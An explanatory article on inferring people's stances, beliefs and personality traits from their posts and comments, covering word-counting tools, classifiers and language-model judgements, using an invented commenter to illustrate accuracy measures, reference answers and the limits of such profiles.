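# Inferring a person's beliefs from their public writing

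## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Inferring beliefs from public writing means using a person's posts, comments or articles to draw conclusions about them that the text doesn't state. People do this informally, and companies and governments do it on purpose. Around 2005, researchers began training programs to estimate personality from blogs, and in the 2010s they moved on to Facebook and Twitter accounts. Those programs usually needed many labelled examples for each trait or opinion. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can work without them, so anyone can paste in a comment history and ask what its author is like.

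How well this works depends on what exactly one is trying to infer, and on what one checks the answer against.

### Five conclusions about one commenter

Take an invented commenter, Ruth, who writes under articles in her local newspaper. Last spring she posted: "The new bus lane adds ten minutes to my drive. They should have built it years ago." Her other comments concern parking, school budgets and the library's opening hours. They are long, and she goes back to correct her typos. A reader might conclude that:

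- she said the bus lane adds ten minutes to her drive
- she supports the bus lane
- she votes for the left
- she is a conscientious person
- she believes nuclear power is dangerous, a subject she has never mentioned

She stated the ten minutes in her comment, so anyone can reread it to check what she said, though not whether the drive really takes longer.

Ruth's support for the bus lane is a stance, which is a position for, against or neutral towards a named target, expressed in a text or a survey answer. Stance is different from tone. She opens with a complaint but supports the lane, much like the example in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), "The policy is harsh but necessary". A cheerful text can also express opposition, as in "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" from *Stance Detection* (2023).

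Researchers define "stance" differently. *Stance Detection* defines it as how an individual would answer a proposition, which makes it a claim about the person as well as the comment. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, call a stance a publicly stated evaluation and an attitude a private one, and expect the two to be related, but not perfectly. The narrower definition of stance, as a position someone has expressed, is more useful here because it leaves open whether Ruth means what she wrote.

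A person's political side is a group label. It can mean how they vote, which party they have joined or what they call themselves, and these don't always match.

*Personality network neuroscience* describes traits as relatively broad dispositions that produce consistent behaviour across different situations. Psychologists commonly work with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A newspaper's comment section is only one situation, so someone who fixes her typos there may be less conscientious elsewhere, for example by filing her taxes late.

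The supposed view of nuclear power is a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case, which doesn't require thinking about it at the time or ever having said it. This makes a belief much harder to infer than a stance. The same belief can lead to different behaviour. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks umbrellas work and would rather stay dry. A belief may produce no visible behaviour, as in the encyclopedia's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. Inferring a belief from a stance is also difficult, because people can hold the same stance for different reasons. Ruth might favour the bus lane because she thinks it will cut pollution, or because her brother drives a bus.

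Philosophers also disagree about what a belief is. If a belief is something like a stored sentence, a profile of Ruth is either right or wrong about whether she has it. Some philosophers hold instead that believing something means fitting a pattern of behaviour. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, two of the best-known defenders of that view, accept that two incompatible readings of a person can sometimes be equally good, with no fact to decide between them. Beliefs also come in degrees, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish someone who is 55% confident from someone who is certain.

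### The reference answer

Nobody can observe Ruth's conscientiousness or her beliefs directly. Researchers therefore score a profile against a reference answer, which is some other record of the same thing, so every accuracy figure measures agreement with that record. For personality, *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2021) states that psychologists consider a "true" profile unattainable, and that self-ratings, outside judges and algorithms are all proxies.

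The standard proxy for traits is a self-report. Ruth would rate how well statements like "I am someone who worries a lot" describe her, and the ratings would add up to a score. She knows things about herself that nobody else does, so self-reports are hard to replace. But *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* points out that such answers often reflect how people think they feel, or how they want others to see them. If Ruth likes to think of herself as organised, she will probably score as conscientious whether or not she is. And if she hides an opinion from her neighbours, she may hide it from a survey company too.

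For stance, researchers more often use annotators, people who read the posts and label them. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, observe that studies of text models mostly rely on this one check and treat the human labels as "ground truth". The check tests whether a program interprets Ruth's writing the way other readers do. If her second sentence was sarcastic and both the program and the annotators missed that, the program's answer still counts as correct. Annotators also see only the text. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, describe tweets about how exhausting it was to have children at home during COVID-19 lockdowns. Some parents who felt that way also supported the lockdowns, so the tweets alone didn't show which side a parent was on.

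A third option is group membership, such as party registration or belonging to a partisan forum. Psychologists say a score has known-groups validity if it separates two groups that are known to differ. This test is convenient, but it ignores variation within each group. Someone who knows that Ruth belongs to a left-wing party still doesn't know what she thinks about nuclear power. Committed members may also be much easier to tell apart than the many people who never join anything.

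Researchers can also check an inference against what the person later does. Low and colleagues call agreement with later scores or behaviour prospective validity. Behaviour is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it has many causes (Ruth may stay home on election day because she is ill), and a single act is a small sample. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* similarly argues that laboratory tasks capture one performance at one moment, while questionnaires capture what a person is typically like.

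The same inferred profile can get different accuracy scores depending on which reference answer it is compared with. For example, the dataset in *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) has four texts from each of 155 people. Each person filled in a Big Five questionnaire, a partner or other close contact filled in the same questionnaire about that person, and two raters judged personality from the texts alone. A program's output could therefore get four different accuracy scores, one for each of these four judgments.

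Joseph and colleagues give three possible reasons why annotators and surveys disagree about the same person: the two measurements come from different times, they measure different things, or one of them contains a mistake. The second reason could apply to their own survey measure, which counted people as "anti-mask" if they said either that masks were ineffective or that they didn't follow mask-wearing guidelines at all closely. Someone who thought masks worked but never wore one would be counted as anti-mask, so the label combines a belief with a behavior.

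Ruth's supposed view of nuclear power is the hardest of the five conclusions to check because annotators have no text to check it against. Someone could ask her directly, but she may hold the belief without ever having put it into words, or she may make up an opinion on the spot to answer a survey question.

### The scores

Suppose four commenters score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a questionnaire scale, and a program gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation (r) is 1 because the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line. The calculation converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of its set, then multiplies each person's two values and averages the products. r ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

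Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. Here it is 1.0, since the program is one point too high for everybody. Guessing the group's average, 2.5, for all four people also gives a mean absolute error of 1.0. So a program can rank people perfectly and still be no closer to their actual scores than someone who has read none of their writing. Conversely, if nearly everyone scores between 3 and 4, guessing 3.5 each time gives a small error but doesn't show how people differ.

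Plain accuracy is misleading when one label, such as "for" or "against", is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 commenters support a bus lane and 10 oppose it, a program that labels everyone a supporter is right 90% of the time. A second program that finds 6 of the 10 opponents but wrongly labels 6 supporters as opponents is also right 90% of the time. The second program is more useful because the first finds no opponents at all.

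Macro F1 shows the difference. Each label has a precision (the share of people given the label for whom it is correct) and a recall (the share of people who should get the label who do). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. The program that never finds an opponent has an F1 of 0.95 for supporters and 0 for opponents, so its macro F1 is 0.47. The second program scores 0.94 and 0.55, for a macro F1 of 0.74. Random guessing between two equally common labels gives about 0.5.

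All of these numbers should be compared with a baseline, the score one could reach without the person's text. The simplest baselines are the most common label and the population average. Better ones use whatever else is known about the person. If 70% of Ruth's district votes for the left, then guessing "left" for everyone who lives there is right 70% of the time, and a program that reaches 75% by reading their comments has gained five percentage points from the text. The program must also be tested on people whose answers were not used to build it. Low and colleagues stress that psychologists often use "prediction" to mean a pattern fitted to the same data they report on, and such a pattern may not hold for new people.

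### What a correlation means for one person

If a profile's scores correlate with a questionnaire at r = 0.29, the two share about 8% of their variance (0.29² = 0.084). Predicting questionnaire scores from the profile gives a typical error only about 4% smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

A more intuitive conversion starts from the median, the score that half of people exceed. If the profile puts Ruth in the upper half, how likely is it that her questionnaire score is in the upper half too? If both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the answer is

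$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.29 this is 0.5 + 0.294/3.142, or about 59%, against 50% by chance.

The formula comes from geometry. After rescaling the scores, one can plot people as a round cloud of points, equally dense in every direction from the centre. People above the median on the profile fill one half of the plane, and people above the median on the questionnaire fill another. With no correlation, the two halves overlap in a quarter of the plane. A positive correlation widens the overlap by an angle of arcsin(r). Dividing the share of people in the overlap by the half whom the profile places above the median gives the formula. East Carolina University's *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* credits this way of reading a correlation to Dunlap (1994), and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*,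 extend it to cut-offs other than the average. In their example, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40, so a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height.

| Correlation (r) | Variance shared | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

These percentages are averages over everyone, but accuracy is much higher for people at the extremes than for people in the middle. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, splits both scores into thirds. At r = 0.25, someone in the top third on one score has a 43.6% chance of being in the top third on the other, compared with 33.3% by chance. For someone in the middle third, the figure is 34.3%, so a middling score carries almost no information. Gardner and Neufeld, in *What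 the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, find the same pattern with tenths. Even at r = 0.50, which psychologists call a large correlation, one score barely helps to place people on the other unless they are near one end.

Random noise in the questionnaire lowers r, so a profile may be somewhat closer to the truth than its score suggests. Statistical corrections for this exist, but as Mõttus notes, they don't remove the uncertainty about where any particular person stands.

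### Groups and individuals

A profile that is right 59% of the time is a poor basis for judging Ruth, but it can still be useful to someone writing to a whole city. Suppose a campaign wants to reach the half of 10,000 commenters who care most about the environment, and its profiles correlate with that concern at 0.29. If it writes to the 5,000 people with the highest scores, about 2,970 of them will belong to that half, compared with 2,500 if it picked names at random. The other 2,030 or so letters waste some postage. An employer or police force making the same mistakes would do more damage, and if the trait it is looking for is rare, most of the people it flags may not have it.

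Totals can also be right when many of the individual labels are wrong. *Stance Quantification* (Küçük, 2021) treats estimating the percentage of texts for and against a target as a separate task from labelling each text. Suppose 600 of 1,000 comments favour the bus lane and 400 oppose it, and a program mislabels 120 of each kind. Its totals are still exactly 600 and 400, despite 240 wrong labels. The totals are only right if the errors balance. If opponents of the bus lane mostly don't comment, even perfect labels will give the wrong answer about the city, and collecting more comments won't fix it.

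Finally, a pattern across people may not hold within any one of them. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone: people with mood disorders have higher levels on average, but it doesn't follow that most people's cortisol rises when their mood gets worse. Likewise, even if commenters who use "I" a lot turned out to be more anxious than others, Ruth needn't be more anxious in a week when she uses it more than usual.

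## How a profile is built from posts and comments

To profile Ruth, someone has to collect her posts and comments, remove any text that isn't hers, and decide whether enough is left. They then score the texts, combine the scores into one judgement of her, and check that judgement. Different choices in these steps, even the ones that look routine, can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

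### Collecting and cleaning the texts

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic forums called subreddits. They picked 1,000 people whose comments were well received in r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats, then downloaded up to 100 of each person's recent comments from anywhere on the site. They dropped comments shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 1,000 (a token is a word or part of one). Most Reddit comments are too short to judge alone, so they joined each person's comments from the same subreddit into a single text, which left about 23 texts per person.

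They also excluded every comment from r/Conservative and r/democrats. Those forums had supplied the labels, so a program given those comments could have identified the forum instead of inferring anything about the person. Someone profiling a stranger outside a study would keep these comments, since they are probably the most revealing ones the person has written.

The next step is to remove other people's words. Ruth might paste in a paragraph by the mayor in order to attack it. Platforms usually mark reposts, which makes them easy to filter, but they don't mark text that someone has copied by hand. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested how much sign-off names and quoted text helped programs tell which of 20 people at the energy company Enron had written an email. A program that counted words and short strings of letters was right 94% of the time with that text included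 and 85% with it removed. A second program, which relied more on style, fell from 71% to 58%.

Deleting reposts discards evidence about the people who shared them. One solution is to record that Ruth shared something but leave its words out of any analysis of how she writes.

### How much text is enough

Methods that count words need a lot of text. Ruth's bus-lane comment has 17 words, and its only first-person word, "my", makes up 5.9% of it. If she had written "the drive" instead of "my drive", the figure would be zero. LIWC's *How It Works*, the guide to a widely used word-counting program, advises scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words and describes results from 10,000 words as far more reliable than results from 100. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) required at least 1,000 words from each Facebook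 user. Users averaged 4,129 words across 206 status updates.

A few posts can be enough to judge a person's stance on a subject if the posts mention it. In *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model tweets by people whose stances on Donald Trump, mask-wearing and racial equality they had already labelled. With only five tweets per person, GPT-4o generally did better when the tweets mentioned the subject than when they didn't. With 10 or 20 tweets that didn't mention it, the model did about as well as with tweets that did.

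Adding more text doesn't always improve a profile. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models estimate personality from Facebook posts. For the longest texts, they gave the models progressively larger portions. The errors didn't fall steadily, and some estimates got worse. One small model, Gemma, stopped giving valid answers beyond roughly 3,500 words. This test used only six people's texts, so it is weak evidence about how much text is best, but it is a reason not to paste in everything.

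Requiring a minimum number of posts changes who is in a study. Di Cursi and colleagues required 25 posts per person, which left 125 of the 250 people in their dataset. Their accuracy figures therefore describe people who post a lot, and may not hold for people who rarely post.

### Six ways to score the texts

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words in fixed categories | A text and a ready-made dictionary | Percentages, such as 5% positive-emotion words |
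| Open vocabulary | Texts and questionnaire scores from thousands of people | Words, phrases and topics that go with each trait |
| Trained classifier | Texts by labelled people, then a new person's text | A label or a probability |
| Stance detection | A text and a named target | For, against or neither |
| Zero-shot judgement | A text and a question | A label or score, sometimes with a confidence rating |
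| Questionnaire filling | A person's texts and a questionnaire | An answer to every item, which add up to trait scores |

These overlap somewhat. Stance detection is really a task, and either a trained classifier or a language model can do it.

**Counting words.** LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) compares each word of a text with more than 100 dictionaries, for categories such as anger or family. If 50 words of a 1,000-word speech are in the positive-emotion dictionary, LIWC outputs 5.0%. Connecting that percentage to a trait requires correlations from earlier research, and these are weak. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) checked several of them in 2,348 essays. Extraverts used more positive-emotion words (r = 0.10) and neurotic people used more negative-emotion words (r = 0.19). With a correlation of 0.19, a prediction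 puts a person on the correct side of the trait's median about 56% of the time.

Word-counting programs typically fail by counting a word in the wrong sense. LIWC counts "mad" as anger, even when someone is mad about a new girlfriend. LIWC's guide calls the program "a relatively crude instrument" but argues that such mistakes seldom matter, because a happy writer will use plenty of other happy words. That is reasonable for occasional mistakes, but less so when someone's job or hobby uses a word differently every time. Schwartz and colleagues repeat a warning from two political scientists that "crude" may be negative in a student essay but neutral in an energy report, where it describes oil. A program that always counts the word as negative could repeatedly misread a petroleum engineer as gloomy.

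**Open vocabulary.** Schwartz and colleagues drew their words from the data instead of a preset dictionary. They used status updates from about 75,000 volunteers who had also taken a personality test. They extracted single words, two- and three-word phrases whose words occur together more often than chance would predict, and topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. They then correlated each of these with each trait, adjusting for age and gender. Neurotic people were more likely to write "sick of", and emotionally stable people were more likely to mention basketball and church. Introverts were more likely to mention anime and Pokémon, which researchers would probably not have thought to include in an introversion dictionary.

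Finding the words that go with a trait takes a very large sample. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words that men and women use at different rates, a random sample of 50 people gave no reliable results, 500 people gave 7, and 50,000 gave 13,152. The word lists also go out of date, and a word that went with a trait on Facebook in 2010 may not go with it in a newspaper's comment section now.

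**Trained classifiers.** A classifier combines many such clues into one prediction. It turns each text into numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and training finds the weights on those numbers that best separate people with one label from people with another. The labels describe people, but the training examples are often single posts. Loh and colleagues therefore gave every tweet its author's label, so if someone who opposed Trump tweeted about putting oil in her hair, the tweet was labeled anti-Trump. With enough tweets, most of this noise should average out. A more persistent problem is that the weights are fitted to the people and the website in the training data. Ruth's posts about parking may contain few of the clues used by a classifier trained on partisan Redditors.

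Stance detection programs typically pick from labels such as favour, against and none, as *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) describes. In *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic posts whose entrants used models as recent as GPT-5.5, the most widespread error was to label neutral or irrelevant posts as for or against. If Ruth asks when the bus lane opens, such a program may count her as a supporter. A program can also fail to focus on the topic it is asked about. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) gives the example of a user who agreed that parents should check their children's homework, but whom the program labelled as against it because it relied on the emotional tone of the conversation.

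Language models now often label the training data for classifiers that are cheaper to run. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions of the Israel-Gaza war, used this approach. The language model's labels matched a human annotator's 87% of the time, but there was only one annotator, so the figure can't show whether other readers would have agreed. The classifier can also learn any slant in the language model's labels and apply it to every comment it processes.

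**Zero-shot judgement** means simply asking a language model what the author believes. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text and asked it to identify the author's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The model was close to guessing on texts with the lowest confidence rating, but its macro F1 was above 0.8 on those with the highest.

The model typically fails by treating a loose association as if it applied to everyone. GPT-4o tended to be more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla, "boomer" or Taylor Swift. Those associations help on average, but they are misleading for a Republican who likes Taylor Swift. Loh and colleagues also told GPT-4o to make an educated guess and offered only "Support" and "Against", so it would have assigned a view on masks even to someone who had none.

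**Questionnaire filling.** One can also ask a language model to answer a personality test as Ruth, rather than to describe her. This use is often called a digital twin. Di Cursi and colleagues used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait. The model chose an answer from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", or "NA" if the text didn't help. They tried putting all 60 items in one prompt, which takes one request per person, and asking about each item separately, which takes 60 requests but keeps each prompt short.

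The scoring works as it would for a human. Suppose the model gives Ruth 4 out of 5 for "I am the life of the party" and 2 for "I do not talk a lot". Agreeing with the second item indicates introversion, so its score is flipped to 4, and her average for extraversion is 4.

This method tends to produce answers close to those of a typical person. In one setup, GPT-4's average error on openness was only 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The model described nearly everyone as fairly open, which was true of most people in the dataset.

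It isn't clear that having a model answer a questionnaire as the author makes its inferences more accurate. Popa, Cola and colleagues, in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, compared this method, using 50 items, with asking GPT-4 to rate authors as an outside evaluator. The questionnaire method did slightly better on Facebook posts and slightly worse on student essays, and neither method was far above chance.

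### From single texts to a person

Most of these methods can score one text at a time, so something has to turn the results into a judgement of the author. Lee and colleagues compared three rules. Suppose a model has judged five of Ruth's texts:

| Text | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican | 2 |
| 2 | Republican | 2 |
| 3 | Republican | 1 |
| 4 | Democratic | 5 |
| 5 | Democratic | 4 |

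A majority vote ignores confidence and makes her a Republican, by three texts to two. The confidence-weighted average counts each Republican text as 1 and each Democratic text as 0, and weights them by confidence:

$$\frac{2 + 2 + 1}{2 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 4} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

This is below 0.5, so she is classified as a Democrat. The maximum-confidence rule takes a majority vote among only the texts with the highest rating. Here only text 4 has that rating, so this rule also classifies her as a Democrat.

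The maximum-confidence rule did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text that Lee and colleagues tried. This makes sense if most of what people write reveals little about their politics, since a majority vote gives a comment about parking as much weight as one about abortion. But relying on a few texts is risky when one of them is misleading. If text 4 turns out to be a quotation and is removed, the weighted average becomes 5/9, or 0.56, which classifies Ruth as a Republican again. The maximum-confidence rule then uses text 5 and still classifies her as a Democrat.

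Another option is to give the model all the texts at once. Loh and colleagues compared this with judging 50 tweets one by one and taking a majority vote. For Trump, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each label) was 0.85 with all the tweets together and 0.71 with one at a time. For masks and racial equality, the gap was under two percentage points. Loh and colleagues suspect that the clearer tweets help the model interpret the ambiguous ones.

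Part of the gap for Trump arose because the single-tweet judgements were biased towards one label. A majority vote doesn't remove a bias that affects every text. Loh and colleagues partly corrected it by moving the cut-off for calling someone a supporter, but choosing a new cut-off requires data from people whose stance is already known.

### Irony, quotation and borrowed voices

All six methods work best when people write in their own voice and mean what they say. Suppose Ruth's neighbour writes, "Great, another bus lane, just what we needed." A word counter counts "great" as a positive emotion word, but this error has little effect among a few thousand other words. Open-vocabulary methods and trained classifiers get the remark right only if people in the training data used the phrase sarcastically often enough to leave a pattern. Missing the sarcasm matters more in stance detection, because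 it classifies an opponent of bus lanes as a supporter. In *StanceEval 2026*, irony accounted for a substantial share of the errors on two of the targets, including women driving.

A language model may recognize sarcasm if it can see the rest of the conversation. If the model misses it, the remark may get a high confidence rating, because sarcasm can sound very emphatic, and under some combining rules that one remark could decide the whole profile. When a model fills in a questionnaire, one misread remark can affect the answers to several items.

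Quotations left in after cleaning cause similar trouble, because they add someone else's words to the word counts and someone else's opinions to the stances. The risk is especially high when a model fills in a questionnaire. In their item-by-item prompt, Di Cursi and colleagues told the model to treat the text as "ground truth" about itself, so an insult that Ruth quotes to complain about it could become part of her inferred personality.

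Role-play is harder to filter because the author wrote the words. Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write fiction. If Ruth posted a story there narrated by a murderer, a word counter would count the angry words, a classifier would process the story like any other text, and a model answering as "the author" might answer as the murderer. Labeling each text with its forum's name would help a language model here, and so would leaving out fiction forums.

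People also argue for fun. Lee and colleagues used a second dataset from Debate.org, where one person argued for a proposition and another against it. A debater who takes a side for practice may write a case that sounds sincere. Stance detection can then label the text correctly but be wrong about what the debater believes, and a better model won't fix that if the text contains no hint that the debater doesn't hold the view. Someone who argues both sides in different debates may have an average stance near the middle, just as a moderate would.

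Finally, suppose Ruth's brother, the bus driver, sometimes posts from her account. Word counts and questionnaire answers will blend the two of them into a profile that fits neither. A majority vote will tend to describe whoever posts more, and the maximum-confidence rule will tend to describe whoever is more outspoken. Differences in style might reveal that two people are posting. Malik and Awan's programs picked the right author of a blog post out of 50 candidates about 81% of the time, but they had many earlier posts by each candidate for comparison. Someone examining Ruth's account wouldn't know how many authors to look for.

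### AI-written posts

That kind of detection becomes much harder if Ruth and her brother both tidy up their comments with a chatbot. When Malik and Awan had a small language model rewrite the blog posts to be clearer and more professional, their style-based program's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%. Commercial assistants had nearly as large an effect, while fixing only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy far less. Collecting more posts didn't solve the problem. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but with rewritten posts accuracy levelled off at around 50%.

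Rewriting by a model also pushes everyone's style in the same direction. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal stories before and after three models had revised them. For each of the 13 style markers it tracked, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. For example, they expanded contractions and replaced repetition with variation. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller but mostly didn't change their direction.

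AI rewriting interferes less with inferring an author's traits than with identifying the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts by people whose traits they knew, then tested them on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini. F1 fell by about 6 percentage points on average. For political affiliation, it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would give 0.49. Some of this loss may come from training on original texts and testing on rewritten ones, so a classifier trained on AI-edited writing might recover part of it.

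The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. When a chatbot had rewritten the text, the classifiers more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats, overestimated authors' ages and underestimated their empathy. An estimate of a whole forum's politics could therefore drift left simply because more members had started using a chatbot.

Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting text erased many known links between word counts and traits. Some of these changes are tiny. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which made it statistically insignificant but would make no practical difference to a profile. The stronger link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words remained, at 0.19 before rewriting and 0.20 after.

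Rewriting should affect stance detection less, because it mostly keeps the meaning. In the same study, 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. I would be more careful with posts that a chatbot writes from scratch. If Ruth asks for "a comment supporting the bus lane", the stance is hers, but the reasons and the strength of feeling may be the chatbot's. A language model that judges her or answers a questionnaire as her would then rely partly on another model's prose.

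Filtering out such posts isn't reliable. Malik and Awan warn that heavily rewritten messages may also get past AI-text detectors, and Sourati and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested how well the detector they used handles text written partly by humans and partly by AI.

### Checking the result

The labels used to test a profile also need checking. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team guessed which of the two partisan subreddits each of 50 comments came from. They were right 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote. This supports using the subreddits as labels for users' politics, but the comments all came from those forums, where people's politics are easiest to see.

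Asking a model again without the posts can also show whether they helped. Di Cursi and colleagues had the models fill in the questionnaire this way. On openness, GPT-4's average error rose from 0.50 to 0.58 without the posts, so they had helped a little. With the posts, Gemma was about as accurate as GPT-4, with an error of 0.49. But its error without them was 0.47, so it had gained nothing from them. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't have revealed this, because the answers barely changed between runs.

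Researchers describing a group can use a program's known error rates to correct the total. Suppose a program recognises 80% of the bus lane's supporters, wrongly labels 10% of its opponents as supporters, and counts 45% of all commenters as supporters. The true share is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 50%. *Whose Side Are You On?* uses this kind of correction, which assumes that the error rates stay about the same over time.

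## Tests against personality and values questionnaires

Programs could predict people's scores on personality questionnaires moderately well before language models arrived. In 2015, Park and colleagues trained one on Facebook posts, and its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.26 to 0.41 across the Big Five traits, averaging 0.37. Meta-analyses of such studies typically find modest correlations that vary a lot with the trait, website and method, according to *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026).

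Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer personality from Facebook posts without being trained for the task. They used data from 1,000 users of MyPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012 and let people take personality tests and donate their posts to research. Each user had completed a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. The models rated the latest 200 in batches of 20, from 1 to 5 on every trait. The average ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall, a little lower than the correlations for Park's trained program. A correlation of 0.29 places a person on the correct side of the median about 59% of the time. Accuracy came close to its maximum well before 200 updates, so longer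 histories would probably have helped only a little.

The models also got some gender differences wrong. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, so they missed one difference and added three that the questionnaire didn't show. They ranked people about equally well among women and among men.

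Facebook friends had filled in a short questionnaire about 68 of the users, and their ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at 0.30. Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers, but with only 68 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.50. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that partners and outside raters both consistently did better than GPT-4 in *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, the study in which they also judged 155 writers. The partners had a large advantage because they knew the writers.

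### Why models agree with each other and still miss the person

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. The posts covered the two years before each person filled in a ten-item questionnaire in 2018. Both models received a description of each trait and a year of the person's activity, including shared stories and the number of likes, and rated the person from 1 to 7. They did this ten times for each year. The table gives the results after averaging all the ratings.

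| Trait | Correlation with self-report | Same, corrected for questionnaire noise | Correlation between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The paper's summary gives the corrected figures, 0.18 to 0.31. The uncorrected figures, 0.13 to 0.23, are more comparable with Peters and Matz's 0.29. At those uncorrected levels, the models would place a person on the correct side of the median roughly 54% to 57% of the time. The models did best on extraversion and openness, as trained programs did in a 2018 meta-analysis.

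The two models' ratings matched each other far more closely than they matched people's questionnaire scores. For extraversion, the models' ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other, but Gemini's correlated at only 0.21 with the questionnaire and GPT-4o's at 0.22. If the models agreed only because both sets of ratings reflected what the questionnaire measures, their ratings would correlate at roughly the product of those last two figures, about 0.05. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire raises that product only to about 0.07, so nearly all of the agreement comes from something the questionnaire didn't measure.

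Some of the agreement between the two models could reflect real personality that ten short questions miss. Marengo and colleagues lean towards this view and treat the agreement as a sign that both models are capturing relevant signals. But the models could also agree because they make the same mistakes. Both were given the same posts, and they presumably learned many of the same associations between words and character. For example, both might rate Ruth as conscientious because she corrects her typos, even though she files her taxes late.

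People may make the same mistakes as the models. In Peters and Matz's data, the models' ratings of conscientiousness were closer to the friends' ratings than either was to the self-reports. Both sets of ratings may reflect something that people don't admit about themselves, or both may be based on the same misleading cues. Peters and Matz suspect that the models copy biases in human judgement.

A second model is therefore a poor check on the first, and so is asking the same model again. Gemini's ten answers about the same posts were nearly identical, with a reliability of 0.90 or higher for a single answer (1 would mean no variation between runs). Ratings changed more when the posts changed than when the model did. A model's ratings of the same people from two different years' posts correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58.

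Both models rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than people rated themselves. For conscientiousness, the average error was 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random numbers. The error for openness was much lower, at 0.98 compared with 1.90 for random numbers, and Marengo and colleagues calculate that the models removed 72% of the squared error of random guessing. However, always guessing the average without reading the posts would also easily beat random numbers. The correlation for openness was 0.20, so the ratings shared only about 4% of their variance with the self-reports.

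About three-quarters of the participants were women, and about three-quarters were aged 18 to 25. They posted much less than Peters and Matz's users, averaging 35 entries in the final year and 59 in the year before. The smaller number of posts and the very short questionnaire may explain why the correlations were lower.

### How much the posts add

In a November 2026 study, Di Cursi and colleagues had models fill in a questionnaire as each of 125 MyPersonality users. Giving GPT-4 the users' posts reduced its average error on openness only from 0.58 to 0.50 points. Scores drawn at random from the distribution in a reference sample of over 130,000 people were off by 0.68 points on average.

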